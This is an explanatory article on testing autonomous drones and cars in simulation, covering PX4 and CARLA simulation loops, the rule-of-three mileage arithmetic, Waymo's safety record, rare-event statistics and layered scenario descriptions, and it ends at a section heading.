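# Testing autonomous drones and vehicles in simulation: rare and dangerous conditions, repeatability and coverage

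## What a simulated test of a drone or a car consists of

Simulation-based testing of autonomous vehicles means running the software that drives a car or flies a drone inside a computer model of the vehicle and its surroundings. The software receives artificial sensor readings and computes steering or motor commands from them. The model then calculates how those commands would move the vehicle and generates the next readings. Developers test this way mainly because the most important conditions are rare, or expensive or dangerous to create deliberately. For example, it would be dangerous to test on a public road how a car responds when a child runs out from behind a bus in sleet, and a drone crew might wait years for GPS to fail in a gale.

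People draw conclusions of different strengths from simulated tests. A single failed run can show that the software has a fault, provided that the simulator did not cause the failure. Estimating how often the vehicle will fail per kilometre or per flight hour also requires knowing how often the simulated circumstances occur in the real world, so a developer can have excellent evidence of faults but almost none about risk. The claim that a vehicle is safe enough to release is stronger still, because it also covers circumstances that nobody thought to simulate.

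### The software under test

The system under test is whatever the test is meant to judge. For a car, this is usually the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does the whole driving task without a human driver within stated limits. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, describes its usual parts. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) supply raw observations. Perception software finds the vehicles, pedestrians and lane markings in them. Localization estimates where the car is and how it is moving. Planning chooses a manoeuvre and a path, and control turns the path into steering, braking and acceleration. End-to-end systems replace part or all of this chain with a learned mapping from observations to driving commands. Testers can inspect or replace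 the intermediate outputs of a chain of modules, but a single network gives them few places to do so.

In a drone, the counterpart is the autopilot, the flight software that estimates the drone's state and commands its motors. PX4 is a widely used open-source autopilot whose single codebase supports quadcopters, fixed-wing aircraft, ground rovers and boats. It normally runs on a small circuit board called the flight controller. According to the PX4 hardware overview, this board often carries inertial sensors, a compass and a barometer, and connects to the electronic speed controllers that drive the motors.

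The PX4 developers describe the flight software as a pipeline. An estimator combines sensor readings into a vehicle state, and a navigator supplies the route. Controllers compare the estimated state with the desired one and compute a correction. The position controller, for example, takes a desired and an estimated position and outputs a desired attitude (the drone's tilt and heading) and thrust. A mixer then converts the demanded forces into a command for each motor, based on where the motors are on the frame. Failsafe rules run alongside this pipeline and make the drone hold its position, return or land when the battery runs low or the position estimate becomes unreliable. Drones that avoid obstacles or interpret camera images usually do so on a second, more powerful "companion" computer, which sends instructions to the autopilot.

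A simulator has to supply everything the drone's estimator needs. PX4's estimator, EKF2, is an extended Kalman filter. It predicts the drone's motion a moment ahead, then corrects the prediction with each measurement, weighting the two by their uncertainties. Its 24 states include orientation, velocity, position, the slowly drifting errors of the gyroscopes and accelerometers, the local magnetic field and the wind. The gyroscopes and accelerometers together form the inertial measurement unit (IMU). According to the PX4 guide to the filter, EKF2 uses IMU data only for prediction, while GPS, barometer and magnetometer supply the corrections. By default, the filter accepts GPS only after the receiver has reported at least six satellites and a standard deviation of horizontal error under 3 metres for ten seconds, among other checks. A simulated receiver has to pass these checks too, because the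 simulation runs the same code.

### Scenarios, limits and verdicts

A scenario describes the road or airspace, the weather and light, the other actors and how all of these change over time. It may fix every value or give ranges to sample from. Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella (2024) describe a compact format for drone scenarios in *Simulation-based Testing of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles with Aerialist*. Each test file in Aerialist, a test bench for PX4, holds the drone's settings, the simulator's settings (such as wind speed and the size and position of obstacles) and a list of timestamped commands from the pilot or ground station. The file can also include sensor readings that the flight should follow closely.

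Whether a scenario is a fair test of a system depends on the system's operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions its developers designed it for, such as places, speeds, weather and traffic. The term comes from SAE J3016, the standard that defines the six levels of driving automation, but it applies equally well to drones. If a maker limits a delivery drone to winds of 12 metres per second, a crash in winds of 25 metres per second is poor evidence of a fault in the flight control, but it may still reveal a defect in the check that should have kept the drone on the ground.

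Each run ends with a verdict of pass or fail under a stated rule, which may be as simple as a minimum distance to obstacles. PX4's *Integration Testing using MAVSDK*, the guide to the project's automated tests, includes one in which a drone flies a square, returns, and then has 180 seconds to disarm (switch off its motors). The limit is measured in simulated time, so it doesn't depend on how fast the computer runs. For cars, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed testing experts at nine companies, who judged runs by collisions, success and fault rates, human interventions and passenger comfort, among other measures. A verdict covers only what its rule mentions, so a drone could pass the PX4 test even if it flew unsteadily and nearly hit a wall.

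### Closed loops, and how much of the vehicle is real

The cheapest way to test driving software is to play it a recording of camera and lidar data and inspect what comes out. This is an open-loop test. Its inputs can be perfectly real, but they are also fixed: if the software brakes late, the recording carries on as before, with the gap to the car in front that the original driver left. In a closed-loop test the system's actions change what it senses next. Write *x*ₖ for the true state of the vehicle and its surroundings at step *k*, *y*ₖ for the sensor readings and *u*ₖ for the commands. A closed-loop simulation then repeats

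*y*ₖ = *h*(*x*ₖ) + noise,  *u*ₖ = π(*y*₀, …, *y*ₖ),  *x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ),

where *h* is the sensor model, π the software under test, and *f* the physics together with the behaviour of the other actors. An open-loop test fixes the whole sequence of readings in advance and examines π alone. It can catch a missed pedestrian. It cannot show a steering oscillation that grows with each correction, because the corrections have no effect.

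Engineers sort closed-loop tests by how much of the real vehicle takes part.

| Type of test | Driving or flight logic | Onboard computer | Vehicle | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop (MIL) | a computational model | none | simulated | simulated |
| Software-in-the-loop (SIL) | the real code | none; an ordinary computer instead | simulated | simulated |
| Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) | the real code | real | simulated | simulated |
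| Vehicle-in-the-loop (VIL) | the real code | real | real | partly or wholly virtual |

Engineers can use a model-in-the-loop (MIL) test to try out a control law before anyone has written flight code for it. In a vehicle-in-the-loop (VIL) test, a real car might drive round an empty track while a simulator inserts a virtual pedestrian into its sensor data. Eight of the nine people Song and colleagues interviewed described working through a series of stages like this. The early stages allow very large numbers of runs and make faults easier to isolate, while the later ones bring in real parts. Teams return to the early stages whenever the software or the scenarios change.

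The labels are less precise than the table suggests. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that they do not determine which components are real, and recorded six components separately for every study: the scenario, the other actors, perception, localization, actuation and the computer with its driving software. PX4's developers, for example, use "hardware-in-the-loop" (HIL) when the normal firmware runs on a real flight controller and everything else is simulated. According to *PX4 simulation*, a guide from the chip maker NXP, industry often calls this *processor*-in-the-loop and reserves "hardware" for set-ups with more real parts, such as sensors. A reader told that a drone "passed HIL testing" therefore still needs to ask which components were real.

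### One time step of a simulated flight

Gazebo is an open-source robotics simulator with ready-made connections to PX4. A single command compiles PX4 for a desktop computer, starts Gazebo and places a model of the X500, a common research quadcopter, on flat, empty grey ground. PX4's *Gazebo Simulation* lists other options, including a windy world, a world with walls for testing collision prevention, a moving landing platform, and versions of the drone with lidar or a depth camera.

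*Distributed State Estimation for Vision-Based Cooperative Slung Load Transportation in GPS-Denied Environments* (2026) simulates four PX4 drones carrying a shared load in Gazebo, in steps of 4 milliseconds, or 250 a second. Gazebo's *Create System Plugins* describes the phases of each step. In the first phase, extensions to the simulator set the inputs for the step, which here are the rotor speeds that PX4 last commanded. The physics engine then adds up gravity, drag, any contact with the ground, and the thrust of the rotors, which grows roughly with the square of their speed. From these forces and the drone's mass and moments of inertia, it calculates the linear and angular accelerations, then integrates them over 4 milliseconds to get a new velocity, orientation and position. In the last phase, the new state is read-only, and the simulated sensors take their readings from it.

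Perfect readings would make the estimator's task trivial, so the simulator spoils them. The options appear in Gazebo's *sdf::SDF_VERSION_NAMESPACE::Noise Class Reference*. A reading *z* of a true quantity *h*(*x*) comes out as

*z* = *h*(*x*) + *b* + *d*(*t*) + *n*,

with *b* a bias drawn from a normal distribution, *d*(*t*) a bias that wanders slowly over time, and *n* fresh Gaussian noise. The correlation time of the wandering bias, roughly the time over which it keeps its value, is typically about an hour. The simulator can also round the result to the precision of a real instrument. These errors are what EKF2 exists to deal with, and a tester who sets them too low gets a drone that flies better than any real one.

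A connecting program, GZBridge, now passes the readings to PX4 and sets PX4's clock to the simulated time. This keeps the two programs in step and lets a powerful desktop run the flight at six to ten times real speed. The readings appear on PX4's internal message bus as if the drivers of physical sensors had published them, and the real flight code processes them. EKF2 moves its prediction forward with the IMU data and corrects it when a GPS or barometer reading is due. These readings reach a real drone with different delays, so EKF2 makes the corrections on slightly old, buffered data and then carries the result forward to the present. The controllers turn the remaining position error into a desired attitude and thrust, and then into torques, which the mixer converts into four motor commands. GZBridge passes the commands to Gazebo, and the next step begins.

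Some programs in the loop don't run at every step. In the simulation of the four drones, the software that coordinates them and estimates the load's position ran 20 times a second, so the physics advanced twelve or thirteen steps between its updates. *ROSflight 2.0* (2025) describes another autopilot with the same basic arrangement. One module replaces the flight-controller board, another generates sensor readings from the true state, and the firmware between them is the unmodified code that flies the real aircraft.

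A drone simulated with PX4 and Gazebo is defined twice, in PX4's parameters and in the Gazebo model, and the two definitions can disagree. A PX4 forum user reported such a mismatch for the X500 in *Different parameters between gz model and PX4 Airframe*. The PX4 parameters placed a rotor 13 centimetres from the centre along one axis and 22 along the other, while the Gazebo model had 17.4 for both. The mixer was therefore computing commands for a different geometry from the one Gazebo simulated. Feedback control compensates for a modest mismatch of this kind, so it can go unnoticed.

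### The same cycle for a car

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine. Autoware is an open-source driving stack, a collection of programs that exchange messages through the robotics framework ROS 2. The two run together in steps, and a typical step might cover 50 milliseconds. In each step, CARLA moves the other cars and the pedestrians as the scenario prescribes, updates the speed, suspension and tyres of the car under test, and produces camera images, lidar returns, and GPS and IMU readings. A bridge program converts these into the message formats that Autoware uses for real sensors. Autoware matches the lidar returns against a stored map to find the car's position, detects and tracks the objects around the car, predicts their paths, plans a trajectory, and outputs a steering angle and an acceleration. The bridge converts these into throttle, brake and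 steering values, which CARLA applies in the next step.

A simulated car test uses the same loop as a drone test, but the main difficulties are different. A quadcopter in open air contends mostly with its own dynamics and the wind, so its test depends heavily on the physics engine and the noise model. A car at town speeds has fairly predictable dynamics. Its task is hard because of the street's appearance and the behavior of other people, and developers have to program that behavior. If a simulated pedestrian keeps walking at a constant pace whatever the car does, the loop is closed only for the car, whereas a real pedestrian might have jumped back or frozen.

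Simulators for drones and cars have begun to merge. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026), a survey of research on drones that follow instructions in ordinary language, covers CARLA-Air, which runs CARLA and the drone simulator AirSim in a single process with a shared physics step.

### Where the sensor readings come from

The simplest way to feed a driving stack is to skip the sensors and give the planning software a list of objects with their positions, sizes and speeds, taken directly from the simulator. Gazebo includes a "logical camera" that reports the models inside a given volume without producing an image. Object lists are fast to compute, and they isolate the planner. If the car hits a cyclist who was on the list, perception is not to blame. But they don't test whether perception would have found the cyclist. A chief engineer at a Chinese car maker told Song and colleagues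 that object-level models can often represent traditional rule-based systems, whereas learned systems depend more and more on large volumes of data from several sensors. A fully end-to-end system has no place to insert an object list.

The equivalent shortcut for a drone is to bypass the estimator and give the controller the true state. *UWB Meets Crazyflow* (2026) extends a simulator of small indoor drones with a switch between the true state and the output of a 19-state Kalman filter. In *Actuator-Lag-Aligned Composite Learning for Adaptive Quadrotor Control Under a Rotor-Command Activity Budget* (2026), PX4 flew simulated paths with its estimator in the loop, and a standard controller had a tracking error of 329 millimetres without wind and 514 millimetres with wind, measured against the drone's own estimate. The errors were smaller when the controller received the true state. The paper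 attributes the difference to the estimates, which stand still between updates and then shift as GPS and barometer corrections arrive. The true-state runs were meant to separate the controller's errors from the estimator's, but they would understate the errors of a drone that has to fly on GPS.

To test perception, the simulator has to produce the data that the sensors would. For a camera, it renders an image from three-dimensional shapes, materials and lights, as a video game does. For lidar, it traces a ray for each laser pulse, finds the first surface the ray meets and reports the distance, adding noise and dropping some returns. Wet asphalt, glass and fog are harder to simulate this way than clean, dull surfaces, because real pulses scatter, pass through or bounce more than once.

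PX4's *Симуляція*, the Ukrainian edition of its simulation guide, describes Gazebo's display as photorealistic. *AgiPIX* (2026), a paper on an indoor inspection drone, says it is not, though it finds Gazebo's dynamics generally sufficient. *AgiPIX* runs PX4 inside Isaac Sim, an NVIDIA simulator with physics-based rendering; others use AirSim, which is built on the Unreal engine, or Flightmare, which is built on Unity. Checking whether the perception software gives the same output for the rendered scene as for the real one is more useful than judging whether the scene is photorealistic, because an image that convinces a person may still cause errors in a neural network, and a detector that relies on outlines may need only a crude image.

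A newer approach rebuilds the scene from recordings. A vehicle drives or flies through a place with its cameras and lidar running, and an algorithm fits a three-dimensional representation to the data until views computed from it match the recorded ones. In the popular method of Gaussian splatting, this representation consists of a great many small, translucent, coloured blobs. The developer can then move the virtual camera off the recorded path, so a closed-loop test can run in a scene that looks like the real street. Quality usually drops as the camera moves away from the recorded path, because the data doesn't cover surfaces such as the far side of a parked van. The sunlight of the recording day also stays in the scene unless somebody removes it. Other learned methods make a rendered picture look like a photograph or, in the case of generative world models, generate the sensor readings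 directly. Lambertenghi and colleagues class all of these readings as synthetic, however much real data went into them.

### What a software run leaves out

PX4 runs its real flight code in a desktop simulation, but not on the flight controller's hardware. On a flight controller, PX4 runs under NuttX, a small real-time operating system, as separate tasks that each have a fixed amount of working memory. On Linux or macOS, the same modules run as threads of a single process on a far faster processor. Simulated time also stops while the desktop finishes its calculations, so a computation that would miss its deadline on the flight controller never misses it in the simulator.

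Hardware-in-the-loop testing puts the real processor back in the test. In the classic set-up, described in PX4's *HITL Simulation*, the simulator runs on a development computer and exchanges data with the board over a USB or serial cable. A wired network also works if the board supports it, but Wi-Fi is usually too unreliable. PX4's *Hardware Simulation* describes a variant that needs no second computer because a compact physics model runs on the flight controller itself. This is much easier to set up, but it supplies no camera or lidar data, and the simulation adds load to the processor whose timing is being tested.

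The PX4 developers recommend hardware-in-the-loop tests because they exercise more of the flight code than a desktop run and can reveal problems that a desktop run hides. NXP recommends the desktop run instead, on the grounds that it represents real flight better because the hardware mode bypasses several software components. MathWorks' *PX4 Hardware-in-the-Loop System Architecture* partly explains the disagreement. In this mode, no sensors start on the board and its actuators are disabled, so the run tests the operating system, memory and scheduling but not the sensor drivers or motor outputs. PX4's advice therefore suits a team worried about missed deadlines, but either kind of run is of little help in finding a faulty gyroscope driver.

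A vehicle's internal wiring also delays signals. In a car, commands to the brakes and steering travel over a shared data bus, where they may wait behind other messages. In a drone, readings travel over short links from the sensor chip to the processor. PX4's hardware mode replaces those links with a cable to the simulator, so a test in that mode includes the cable's delays instead of the links' own. Reproducing the real delays requires a test bench with the vehicle's own bus, controllers and perhaps actuators connected.

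Vibration is even harder to simulate. Most of PX4's IMU drivers sample the sensor a thousand times a second, because motors and propellers shake the frame quickly. A simulation that advances 250 times a second cannot represent any oscillation above 125 cycles per second. Engineers can add recorded vibration to the simulated readings, but they have to run a particular frame's motors, on a test stand or in flight, to find out how it shakes with a chipped propeller.

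Software can imitate the symptoms of broken hardware. PX4's *Simulation* points users to ways of triggering a GPS failure or a draining battery, which is a good test of the failsafes. Simulating failures this way does not show which symptoms a loose connector or an overheating speed controller would cause. On a hardware bench, an engineer can pull out the connector and see what happens. Testing faults in brakes, tyres or motors requires the vehicle itself, in a vehicle-in-the-loop test or on a proving ground, and only outdoor tests expose the real sensors to real rain and low sun. These tests are slow to prepare. Song and colleagues interviewed a tester at a testing service provider who described fitting a car with cameras, GPS modules and equipment for reading its internal signals before the first test could start.

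## Rare events and the cost of waiting for them

Engineers use several terms for troublesome conditions, often loosely. An edge case is a rare condition, or combination of conditions, in which a system may fail. What counts as rare depends on the operational design domain (ODD). Snow is routine for a car designed for Oslo but an edge case for one designed to drive in Lisbon all year round.

A corner case is a combination of conditions that are each ordinary, such as low sun, wet asphalt and a white lorry crossing the road. Most corner cases are also edge cases, because each added condition makes the combination much rarer. If a drone spends one hour in a hundred in strong wind and loses GPS once in a thousand hours, and the two are unrelated, it will lose GPS in strong wind about once in 100,000 hours.

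An out-of-distribution input differs from the data used to train a learned component, but it may be common in the world. For example, a new model of electric scooter can become widespread within months and still be out of distribution for a detector trained the year before.

The term "unknown hazard" comes from ISO 21448, the standard on harm that a vehicle causes when nothing in it has broken, for example because its perception is not good enough for the situation. The standard classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. An unknown hazard is a hazardous scenario that the development team has not identified, even if it occurs often.

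A flooded road in a city that floods every year is hard to classify under these definitions. If water covers a few streets for two days a year, flooding is very rare per mile driven. A single car might go years without meeting it, but a fleet of a thousand cars will meet it every year. Rarity therefore depends on the unit of exposure. For a fleet operator, the sensible unit is the fleet's yearly exposure, which makes the flood a routine seasonal condition. If the ODD excludes standing water, the car doesn't have to drive through the flood, but it does have to recognize the water and stop in time, and that is what needs testing. The flood is a known hazard under any of these definitions, since everyone in the city knows about it.

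Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has generated simulated scenes of a tornado, an elephant, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. It describes such exceedingly rare events as almost impossible to capture at scale in reality. That is a fair description of a flood with floating furniture, but an operator in a city with annual floods could record ordinary flooded streets every rainy season.

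### The argument from rarity

The usual case for simulation runs as follows.

1. The failures that matter most, especially deaths, are rare per mile even for human drivers.
2. Showing by driving alone that a failure is rarer than one in *N* miles takes several times *N* miles.
3. No developer can drive that far before release.
4. Developers can't make up the difference by creating the dangerous conditions on public roads, because people would get hurt.
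5. A simulator can create those conditions at will, without hurting anyone.

The first premise is well documented, and the fourth is hard to dispute, though testing with dummies on a proving ground avoids the problem for some scenarios. The second is a statistical claim that holds under particular assumptions. The third depends on the size of the fleet, and fleets have grown a great deal since people first made the argument. Even if all five premises hold, they establish only that developers need some evidence besides driving, and that simulation can put the software into the relevant conditions. They don't establish that the software will behave in simulation as it would on the road.

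### The rule of three

Suppose that a car has the same small probability *p* of failing in every mile, and that miles are independent of one another. The probability of driving *n* miles without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, which gives

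*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than this bound, there would be less than a 5% chance of driving *n* miles without a failure. A million miles without a failure therefore give a bound of about 300 failures per 100 million miles. For deaths, that is about 275 times the 2013 rate on US roads of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

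Bringing the bound down to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles takes 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million). *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, made this figure famous. It calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Even a car that is safer than the human average can easily fail this test. A car exactly as safe as the average has only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. By the same formula, a car with half the human death rate has a 22% chance, and one with a tenth of it has a 74% chance. Kalra and Paddock therefore treated 275 million miles as a lower bound and asked two further questions that allow for deaths during the test. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a developer has to observe (1.96/0.2)²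 ≈ 96 deaths. Even more driving is needed for an 80% chance of detecting that a car is 20% safer than human drivers.

| What the miles should show about deaths | Miles needed | Time for Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars | Time at 200 million miles a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no deaths in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years | 16 months |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 44 years |
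| A rate 20% below the human one | 11.3 billion | 518 years | 57 years |

The last column is roughly the pace of Waymo's fleet in the spring of 2026. At that pace, only the first of the three rows is practical.

Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so the same method needs far fewer miles for them. Kalra and Paddock calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show that they match the human injury rate, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash to show the same for crashes.

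These numbers rest on several assumptions. The human rate covers every kind of vehicle, including motorcycles, and every kind of road. Kalra and Paddock treated it as fixed and exactly known, although it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. They also assumed no prior knowledge about the car. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to existing confidence. That approach can reduce the mileage needed, but the result depends heavily on how much prior confidence the evidence justifies, and the post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

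### What Waymo's mileage can establish

In 2016, Google's cars (now Waymo's) had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's own safety data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The total at the end of March was just over 220 million, so the fleet added about 50 million in three months.

The total is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it doesn't answer their question, because the rule of three needs a count of deaths and Waymo's comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. The units also differ, since the national figure counts people killed while Waymo counts its vehicles involved in crashes. Mixing up such units causes large errors. Waymo points out that in 2022 US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve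 more than one vehicle. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's rate of crashed vehicles with the lower figure would make the fleet look much worse than it was.

The evidence is strong for serious injuries and deaths combined. Waymo reports 95% fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 55. That implies about 3 crashes instead of 58, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

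The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, independently checked Waymo's record in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, they found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Results by city ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because none of them publishes its mileage.

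The miles are weak evidence about places and conditions that the fleet hasn't driven in. None of the cities in Waymo's comparison gets appreciable snow, and its human benchmarks leave out freeways. The injury counts are also biased slightly downward, because an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Nearly half of Waymo's miles carry no passenger, according to California regulators' data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

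More importantly, Waymo collected these miles while already operating a taxi service, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked how a developer could demonstrate safety *before* putting cars on sale. Waymo treats the data as a retrospective check and uses a separate review to decide whether a software release is ready. That review is based on a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable).

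### Why a software change weakens old mileage

The rule of three assumes one failure rate for all *n* miles. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, name software updates as one reason this may not hold. A new version might fix a fault that caused most of the old crashes, or introduce one that was absent during the earlier miles. A total of 271 million miles combines the records of many versions, so strictly speaking it doesn't describe any single version.

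If a developer with 200 million miles a year released new software every six weeks and treated each version as a new car, each version would collect about 23 million miles before the next release reset the count. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would be 13 per 100 million miles, twelve times the human rate in 2013.

Discarding all the old miles after any change would be too strict. A change to the passenger display shouldn't affect braking, and a version with a new planner may keep the old perception, maps and hardware. But a developer who wants to count the old mileage needs to show that the change didn't affect the relevant behaviour. The mileage itself isn't evidence of that, because the new version hasn't driven it. Rerunning earlier scenarios on both versions can provide some of the evidence, and in simulation this takes hours instead of months.

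### The same arithmetic in flight hours

For drones, the natural unit of exposure is usually the flight hour, and the rule of three still applies. To show with 95% confidence that a drone crashes less than once in 100,000 hours, an operator needs 300,000 hours without a crash. A fleet of 100 drones that each fly two hours a day would need about four years to reach that total, and about 41 years to show a rate below one crash in a million hours.

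Flight hours can mislead more easily than miles. If a drone's flights last 20 minutes, those 300,000 hours contain 900,000 flights, each with a take-off and a landing, and an operator worried mainly about botched landings should count flights. A survey drone that hovers for hours over a calm field accumulates hours quickly but provides almost no evidence about how it handles gusts between buildings. Hardware changes matter as much as software changes, because a heavier camera or a different propeller alters how the aircraft responds. Outsiders also need the operator to publish its flight hours before they can calculate a rate, just as IIHS needed Waymo's mileage.

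### The curse of rarity

The same shortage of informative data affects development as well as testing. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, write that when the relevant events are very rare, most data contain little information about them, so the amount of data needed grows sharply as the events become rarer.

The rarity of dangerous events is a separate problem from the better-known curse of dimensionality, which comes from the number of variables. Approximating a function of *d* variables on a grid to within an error ε may take on the order of (1/ε)ᵈ evaluations, or ten billion for ten variables and an error of 0.1. Driving has both problems, since it involves many variables and the dangerous combinations of them are rare.

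Their mathematical argument concerns training. At each step, a learning algorithm averages a quantity *X*, which indicates how to adjust the network, over *n* samples of driving. Suppose that only a small fraction ρ of the samples, the critical ones, provide useful signal, and the ordinary ones add only noise. The algorithm could average *X* over all the samples, or it could first set *X* to zero for the ordinary ones. Both averages have the same expected value, but if the size of *X*² doesn't depend on whether a sample is critical, the variance of the plain average is at least 1/ρ times as large. When one sample in a million is critical, the plain average needs at least a million times as many samples for the same precision.

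The result depends on that assumption, which Liu and Feng think is most plausible early in training, when the network's parameters are still close to random. Their proposed remedy also requires knowing which samples are critical. Crashes alone are not enough, because the network must also learn from near misses. Even in a recorded crash, the part before the danger arises may contain no useful information.

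A simulator can produce safety-critical samples in any quantity, which is a stronger reason to use one than the number of miles it can run. To use these samples to estimate risk as well as find faults, the tester must correct for making dangerous events more frequent than they are in reality, for example by importance sampling.

### What the tests cost

A drone-testing competition gives a sense of the computing involved. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues, 2024) describes how seven programs each had 200 simulated PX4 flights per mission, over six missions, to place obstacles that would make the drone crash or pass too close to them. Each flight ran for up to 500 seconds on six virtual processors with 4 gigabytes of memory.

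That allows at most 8,400 flights. If every flight had used its full time, running them one after another would have taken about 1,170 hours, or less than five days on ten machines. At an assumed rental price of 5 US cents per virtual processor per hour, the whole search would cost about $350. A crew that managed 20 real flights a day would need 420 days to fly as many, not counting repairs.

These simulations took little computing, partly because the world contained almost nothing but a few boxes. Rendering several cameras and a lidar for a car in traffic takes much more, and Waymo notes that long generated scenes are harder to compute and keep stable. Even in the drone competition, the organisers evaluated at most 20 of each program's tests per mission because time and computing were limited.

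For physical testing, Kalra and Paddock give the clearest figures, in fleet-years, but they leave out the risk to other people. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that road testing exposes road users to the failures the tests are meant to find.

### Is a simulated mile worth a real one?

Waymo says that its software has driven billions of miles in virtual worlds. A simulated mile isn't equivalent to a real one for measuring risk. Applying the rule of three to three billion simulated miles would bound the failure rate only in the simulator. If the simulated pedestrians never step out from between parked cars, the bound doesn't cover the risk from real pedestrians who do. Lambertenghi and colleagues call the result false confidence, because the simulator is easier than the real world and real failures never appear in it.

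Liu and Feng's argument strengthens the objection. To simulate traffic realistically, a developer needs a model of how often other people do dangerous things, some of which they do perhaps once in a million opportunities. The developer has to estimate these frequencies from real driving, which provides few examples. A simulator can therefore produce rare events on demand, but it doesn't help the developer estimate how often they really happen.

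A simulated mile does not replace a fixed number of real miles when testing for faults. One simulated kilometre in which a child runs out from behind a bus may reveal more than a year of quiet motorway driving, but the fault it reveals may hardly matter. Zhao and colleagues recall a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years. A team that searches for hard scenarios could spend months fixing such faults, when ordinary driving would have revealed the few that cause most crashes. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither driving miles nor testing chosen scenarios is always better.

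Dangerous events are too rare for physical testing alone to demonstrate safety before release, but this doesn't prove that simulation is enough, with or without road tests. Kalra and Paddock listed simulation as one of several supplements to physical testing, along with mathematical analysis, component tests and limited pilot services. They warned that even with all of these, it may be impossible to establish a vehicle's safety before the public starts to use it.

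## From a hazard to a runnable scenario

To simulate a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, a developer must specify where the van stands, how fast the car is going and when the pedestrian starts to walk. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposed three levels of description that lead from a general hazard like this one to those specific values. Testers of both cars and drones now use the paper's terms.

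A functional scenario describes the situation in words, ideally from an agreed vocabulary. A logical scenario turns the words into parameters and gives each a range of values. It may also add probability distributions, or conditions that link one parameter to another. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter and is the only one of the three that can run.

### One hazard at three levels

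The functional scenario might read: on a straight residential street in daylight, a car approaches a van parked at the kerb, and a pedestrian walks out from behind the van and crosses the car's lane. The table gives a possible logical scenario, with illustrative ranges, and one concrete scenario drawn from it.

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Car's speed when the pedestrian appears | 20–50 km/h | 40 km/h |
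| Car's distance from the pedestrian's path at that moment | 8–40 m | 18 m |
| Sideways gap between the van and the car | 0.5–1.5 m | 1.0 m |
| Pedestrian's speed | 0.8–2.5 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| Friction coefficient between tyres and road | 0.3–0.9 | 0.8 |

The logical scenario must also specify that the car and the pedestrian would collide if neither reacted. Without this condition, in many combinations of parameter values the pedestrian would be safely across before the car arrived.

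Suppose the car is 1.8 metres wide and takes half a second to start braking. In the concrete scenario, it covers 5.6 metres in that half second and another 7.9 metres while braking (*v*²/2μ*g*, where *v* is the speed, μ the friction coefficient and *g* the acceleration due to gravity). It stops more than 4 metres short of the pedestrian. On a slippery road (μ = 0.4), the car would need 21 metres to stop. It would reach the pedestrian's path after two seconds, still moving at 18 km/h, and hit the pedestrian.

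Menzel and his colleagues wanted separate levels because different stages of development have contradictory requirements. The experts who analyse hazards need natural language, while a test bench needs exact values in a machine-readable format. In their example, a car follows a truck round a motorway bend. At the logical level, the word "follows" becomes a condition that the truck's position along the lane is greater than the car's.

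A continuous range contains infinitely many values, so testers have to choose which ones to simulate. Even ten values for each of the five parameters above would make 100,000 concrete scenarios. Testers can pick representative and extreme values by hand or leave the choice to an automated search.

*StellaUAV* (Schmidt and Pretschner, 2022) applies the same levels to drones. One of its logical scenarios combines a temperature of 10 to 30 °C, rainfall of 0.1 to 0.25 centimetres an hour, cloud cover of 10 to 50% and fog that limits visibility to between 200 and 1,000 metres. A concrete scenario drawn from it sets these at 15.2 °C, 0.21 centimetres an hour, 44.8% and 430 metres. Drone scenarios are harder to write than road scenarios because the air has no lanes, junctions or kerbs to limit what can happen. The meaning of terms also depends on the aircraft, so "cold" might mean 5 to 10 °C for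 a drone that flies near the ground and −10 to 0 °C for one that flies high.

### What a scenario file records

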